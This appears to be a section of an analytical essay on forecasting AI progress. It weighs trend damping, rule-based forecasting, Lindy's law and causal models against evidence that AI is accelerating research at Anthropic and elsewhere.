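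Seven months of such data is too little to test a damping factor. For forecasting when AI will do a week of ordinary research work, the internal figures are a better starting point than METR's 40 hours, which would make the forecast too high from the first day, with or without damping.

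## Can knowledge of what drives a trend replace a damping factor?

Knowledge of causes can help a forecaster decide whether to damp a trend, but it rarely shows exactly when or how fast the trend will slow. On yearly business and economic data, a system that used such knowledge forecast more accurately than the damped trend six years ahead, but not one year ahead. For AI, forecasters who model the causes in detail changed their forecasts by years within one year.

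### Rules for when to damp

In 1992 Fred Collopy and J. Scott Armstrong published a system called rule-based forecasting. They wrote its 99 rules after studying how five forecasting experts worked. According to Gardner's *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing* (1999), the system uses 18 features of a series to combine four forecasts: a no-change forecast, a regression line, Holt's method and an older smoothing method by Brown.

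Some of the information comes from the forecaster rather than the data. The forecaster states which way the underlying causes, or "causal forces", push the series. Growth forces push it up and decay forces push it down, whatever its past trend. Supporting forces push it further in the direction of that trend, while opposing forces push against it. Regressing forces pull the series towards a normal level. A warehouse's stock, for example, faces opposing forces, because managers order less when goods pile up.

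The advice is to damp the trend when the forces driving sales, or whatever else is being forecast, oppose it or are unknown. Suppose a shop's sales have risen by 10 units a year to 100. A forecaster who knows that the town is growing can forecast close to 110 and 120 for the next two years. One who knows nothing about the town, or knows a competitor is about to open, should forecast smaller increases. In later work, Armstrong and Collopy advised dropping the trend when it conflicts with the causes, as when sales rise for a product that is becoming obsolete.

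Gardner compared the system with the plain damped trend on yearly series from the first M-Competition. The table covers 90 series in three groups and gives weighted averages of the groups' median percentage errors.

| Method | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Damped trend | 2.8 | 14.8 |
| Rule-based forecasting | 3.0 | 11.9 |
| Equal-weights average of methods | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| No-change | 5.8 | 26.0 |

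For forecasts six years ahead, the rule-based system's error was 44% lower than that of the equal-weights average. The damped trend achieved about 70% of that improvement without using any knowledge of causes.

The system's lead over the damped trend came from two of the three groups, which included some series that changed course abruptly. One series had fallen by 10% over the last six years used for fitting, so the damped trend forecast a further decline, but the series then grew by 250%. Knowledge of the causes might have prevented that error. On the third group, which was easier to forecast, the damped trend was more accurate six years ahead, with an error of 12.8 compared with the system's 14.2.

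Gardner did not have the rule-based system's errors for individual series, so could not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The damped trend also had some human help: Gardner looked at graphs of the full collection of 126 series and removed irrelevant early data from 16 of them. Because the rule-based system applied its rules together, the comparison can't show how much of the system's long-range advantage came from using causal forces.

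### The Golden Rule

Armstrong, Green and Graefe generalised this advice in *Golden rule of forecasting* (2015). Their rule is to be conservative, meaning consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. They advise more cautious trends when a series is unstable, when the causes conflict with the trend, when the short-run and long-run trends point in different directions, or when the forecast period is longer than the historical record. In their review, 102 of 105 papers with experimental comparisons supported their guidelines.

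Robert Fildes and Fotios Petropoulos replied in *Is there a Golden Rule?* (2015) that the rule suits the average case but that forecasters shouldn't apply it automatically. They gave an example in which following the conservative advice made a regression model forecast poorly. Emre Soyer and Robin Hogarth questioned how widely the rule applies and how it handles very unlikely events.

It isn't obvious which forecast is conservative for a fast exponential. A forecast close to today's value is cautious in one sense, but if a quantity has doubled every year for a decade, cumulative knowledge of the past includes that doubling. The condition about the length of the record is easier to apply. METR's time-horizon data begin in 2019, so by this rule forecasters should damp the trend when they forecast more than about seven years ahead, even if the causes seem favourable.

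### Forces for and against faster AI progress

Some forces support the trend in AI progress and others oppose it. One supporting force is revenue, which pays for compute. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

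Much of this acceleration could come from a change in the mix of companies. Todd puts Anthropic's growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 10-fold and 3.5-fold a year, their total grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, although neither has sped up. The total's growth rate then approaches tenfold a year if the faster company keeps up its pace.

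However, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. They expect this to slow progress if AI doesn't contribute to research. Each new improvement may also take more work to find than the last.

Reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results, may have temporarily sped up AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 data, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If reinforcement learning starts at 2% of a developer's compute and grows 25-fold a year while the total grows fivefold, its share reaches 10% after one year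 and 50% after two. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow hardly any faster than the total.

A forecaster can therefore identify an opposing force without knowing when it will outweigh the others. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the United Nations, which repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they then kept falling. Birth rates must stop falling eventually, but knowing this didn't help the UN predict when.

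### Does AI research speed itself up?

If AI does part of the research that improves AI, progress could keep accelerating, which corresponds to a φ above 1. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

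The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

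The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments begun that year and still in use after METR's assessment. The capabilities of OpenAI's best models began to grow about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Growth in the capabilities of Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI research assistants, which were not yet good enough, so Anthropic may have just benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In that case, progress would continue at the new rate without speeding up further.

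The result also depends on which models go into the graph. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fitted quite well if capability jumped when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then grew 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a jump with no change in the growth rate is plausible if you look only at released models, but not once you include METR's data on unreleased models.

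The choice between these explanations can affect a forecast more than damping does. The trend line in METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year. If the speed-up was a single step, the index should gain another 58 points in two years, and damping with φ = 0.9 a year would reduce that to about 50. If the yearly gain keeps multiplying by 1.9, the index should gain 160 points in the same period. One year of faster growth isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

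Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out how much faster researchers must be working. Suppose compute and better algorithms each normally provide half of AI progress. If growth in compute stays the same, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Algorithmic research also needs compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, so that

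$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

Tripling this rate with the same experiment compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimated about ten times after allowing for improvements becoming harder to find, and noted that Anthropic staff had informally reported about twelve. But the result is very sensitive to the exponent on labour, which is 0.5 in this formula. With an exponent of 0.7, tripling the rate takes only about five times as much labour, and with 0.3, about 39 times.

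For progress to keep accelerating, each gain in capability has to make the next one come sooner. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes this as a loop with three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings give the most support to the first step. The findings are also evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, though the shortage could still slow progress later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson left open whether the acceleration would continue.

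The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, was more confident. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Their forecast doesn't depend entirely on feedback. Assuming no further acceleration from automation, a straight-line extrapolation of how well models judge which research to pursue gives July or September 2027. Their full model, which includes feedback, gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast. Extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The choice of what to extrapolate therefore changed the forecast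 date more than feedback did.

Google DeepMind reported no such acceleration in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). So, at least until October, METR's finding about Anthropic may not have applied to every leading developer.

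Faster research wouldn't necessarily speed up AI's effects on the economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly the effects arrive. The need for such change is an opposing force on the use of AI at work, for example, but is little help in deciding whether to damp a benchmark trend. A forecaster could reasonably extend capability in a straight line and still expect its effects to arrive slowly.

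### Lindy's law when the causes are unknown

In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for people who don't trust any model of the causes. The rule assumes that we are looking at the trend from a random point in its life. Let $u$ be the fraction of that life already over, so that a trend that is $a$ years old will last $a/u$ years in total. It lasts at least another $s$ years if $u$ is below $a/(a+s)$. As $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is

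$$P(\text{lasts } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+s}$$

If the AI trend began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the 22% chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9. Alexander expects such a trend to last another seven years "on average", but under this formula seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

The 22% depends on a start date that Alexander calls somewhat arbitrary. Alexander also assumes a Pareto distribution for how long trends last, and wonders what that means for AI. More generally, under a Pareto distribution, a trend that has lasted $a$ years has a $(a/(a+s))^k$ chance of lasting at least $s$ more. Alexander's figure uses $k$ = 1. The table gives the chance that the trend ends within two years.

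| Trend starts with | Age in years | $k$ = 0.5 | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 6% | 13% | 23% |
| GPT-1, as dated by Alexander, 2017 | 9 | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| The usual "scaling era", 2019 | 7 | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| Anthropic's speed-up, 2025 | 1 | 42% | 67% | 89% |

Alexander himself advises counting from the last time the trend changed shape. If the faster growth since 2024 counts as a change, the chance of another within two years is 50%, more than twice the headline figure. That 50% covers changes in either direction, and the 2024 change was a speed-up, so the chance of a slowdown could be lower than 50%.

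A constant φ of 0.9, read as the yearly chance that a trend survives, gives a 19% chance of an ending within two years for every row of the table. The two approaches are closer than they look, though. Suppose every trend has a constant yearly risk of ending, $\lambda$, with $\varphi = e^{-\lambda}$, but the forecaster doesn't know $\lambda$ and starts out treating all values as equally likely. A trend survives $a$ years with probability $e^{-\lambda a}$, so a long record makes high values of $\lambda$ less plausible. Averaging over the remaining possibilities gives

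$$\int_0^\infty a\,e^{-\lambda a}\,e^{-\lambda s}\,d\lambda = \frac{a}{a+s}$$

Lindy's law treats a trend's age as evidence of how long it will last. A forecaster who knows nothing about the damping factor φ can use this evidence, but one who already knows φ from many comparable trends should ignore age.

For a seven-year-old trend, Lindy's law implies an average of 5.9 years' worth of growth over the next ten years, assuming growth stops completely when the trend ends. That is almost the same as with a constant φ of 0.9. Over 30 years, Lindy's law implies 11.3 years' worth, compared with 8.6 for the constant φ. Using Lindy's law instead of ordinary damping therefore makes little practical difference at the horizons of most AI forecasts, unless the forecaster chooses a much later start date for the trend.

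### Too few trends or too many assumptions

Estimating φ properly would require a reference class of comparable trends, some of which have ended. AI offers very few, and they are short. A trend with φ = 0.98 a year has an 87% chance of surviving its first seven years, and one with φ = 0.8 has a 21% chance. Seeing one trend last seven years therefore favours 0.98 over 0.8 by a factor of only about four.

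Four independent records of this kind would favour 0.98 by a factor of about 290. But training compute, capability scores, time horizons and revenue depend on many of the same models and the same investment, so continued growth in all four may be little more evidence than growth in one. People also track these series because they grew. If people would have stopped tracking a series after it stalled, its continued growth is no evidence about φ.

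This objection applies equally to damping with a factor taken from business series and to extending the line because AI trends have held so far. Modelling the causes is therefore attractive, since a forecaster can study chip supply or research labour directly. Alexander asks people who expect AI progress to stop short of some level to either model its drivers, including data-centre growth and better algorithms, or explain why they don't use Lindy's law.

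Such models have many free assumptions of their own, and changing them has substantially moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data and partly because he now thought a time horizon of one year at 80% success would be enough, rather than three years. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

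In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about how much the time-horizon trend will outpace exponential growth, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. In November, they took METR's assessment to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%.

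*AI 2027* has been too fast in some respects and too slow in others. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Evidence from other fields also favours keeping such models simple. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, reviewed 32 papers and found none in which the balance of evidence favoured complex methods. In the 25 papers with numerical comparisons, complexity raised forecast errors by 27% on average. But Green and Armstrong decided for themselves which methods were complex, and their review predates the two complex methods that came first and second in M4. They also do not object to using causal knowledge. They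 call a method simple if the forecast's users can understand it, and they recommend splitting a problem into parts when different forces act on the parts and the parts are easier to predict than the whole.

AI compute partly meets that condition, because outsiders can see large data centres about two years before they open. Beyond two years, a model of causes still needs assumptions about how long investment will keep growing and how quickly new ideas will become harder to find. A forecaster who avoids choosing φ for capability has to make similar choices for each cause. If a model multiplies three causes and overestimates each by a factor of 1.5, the result is about 3.4 times the true value.
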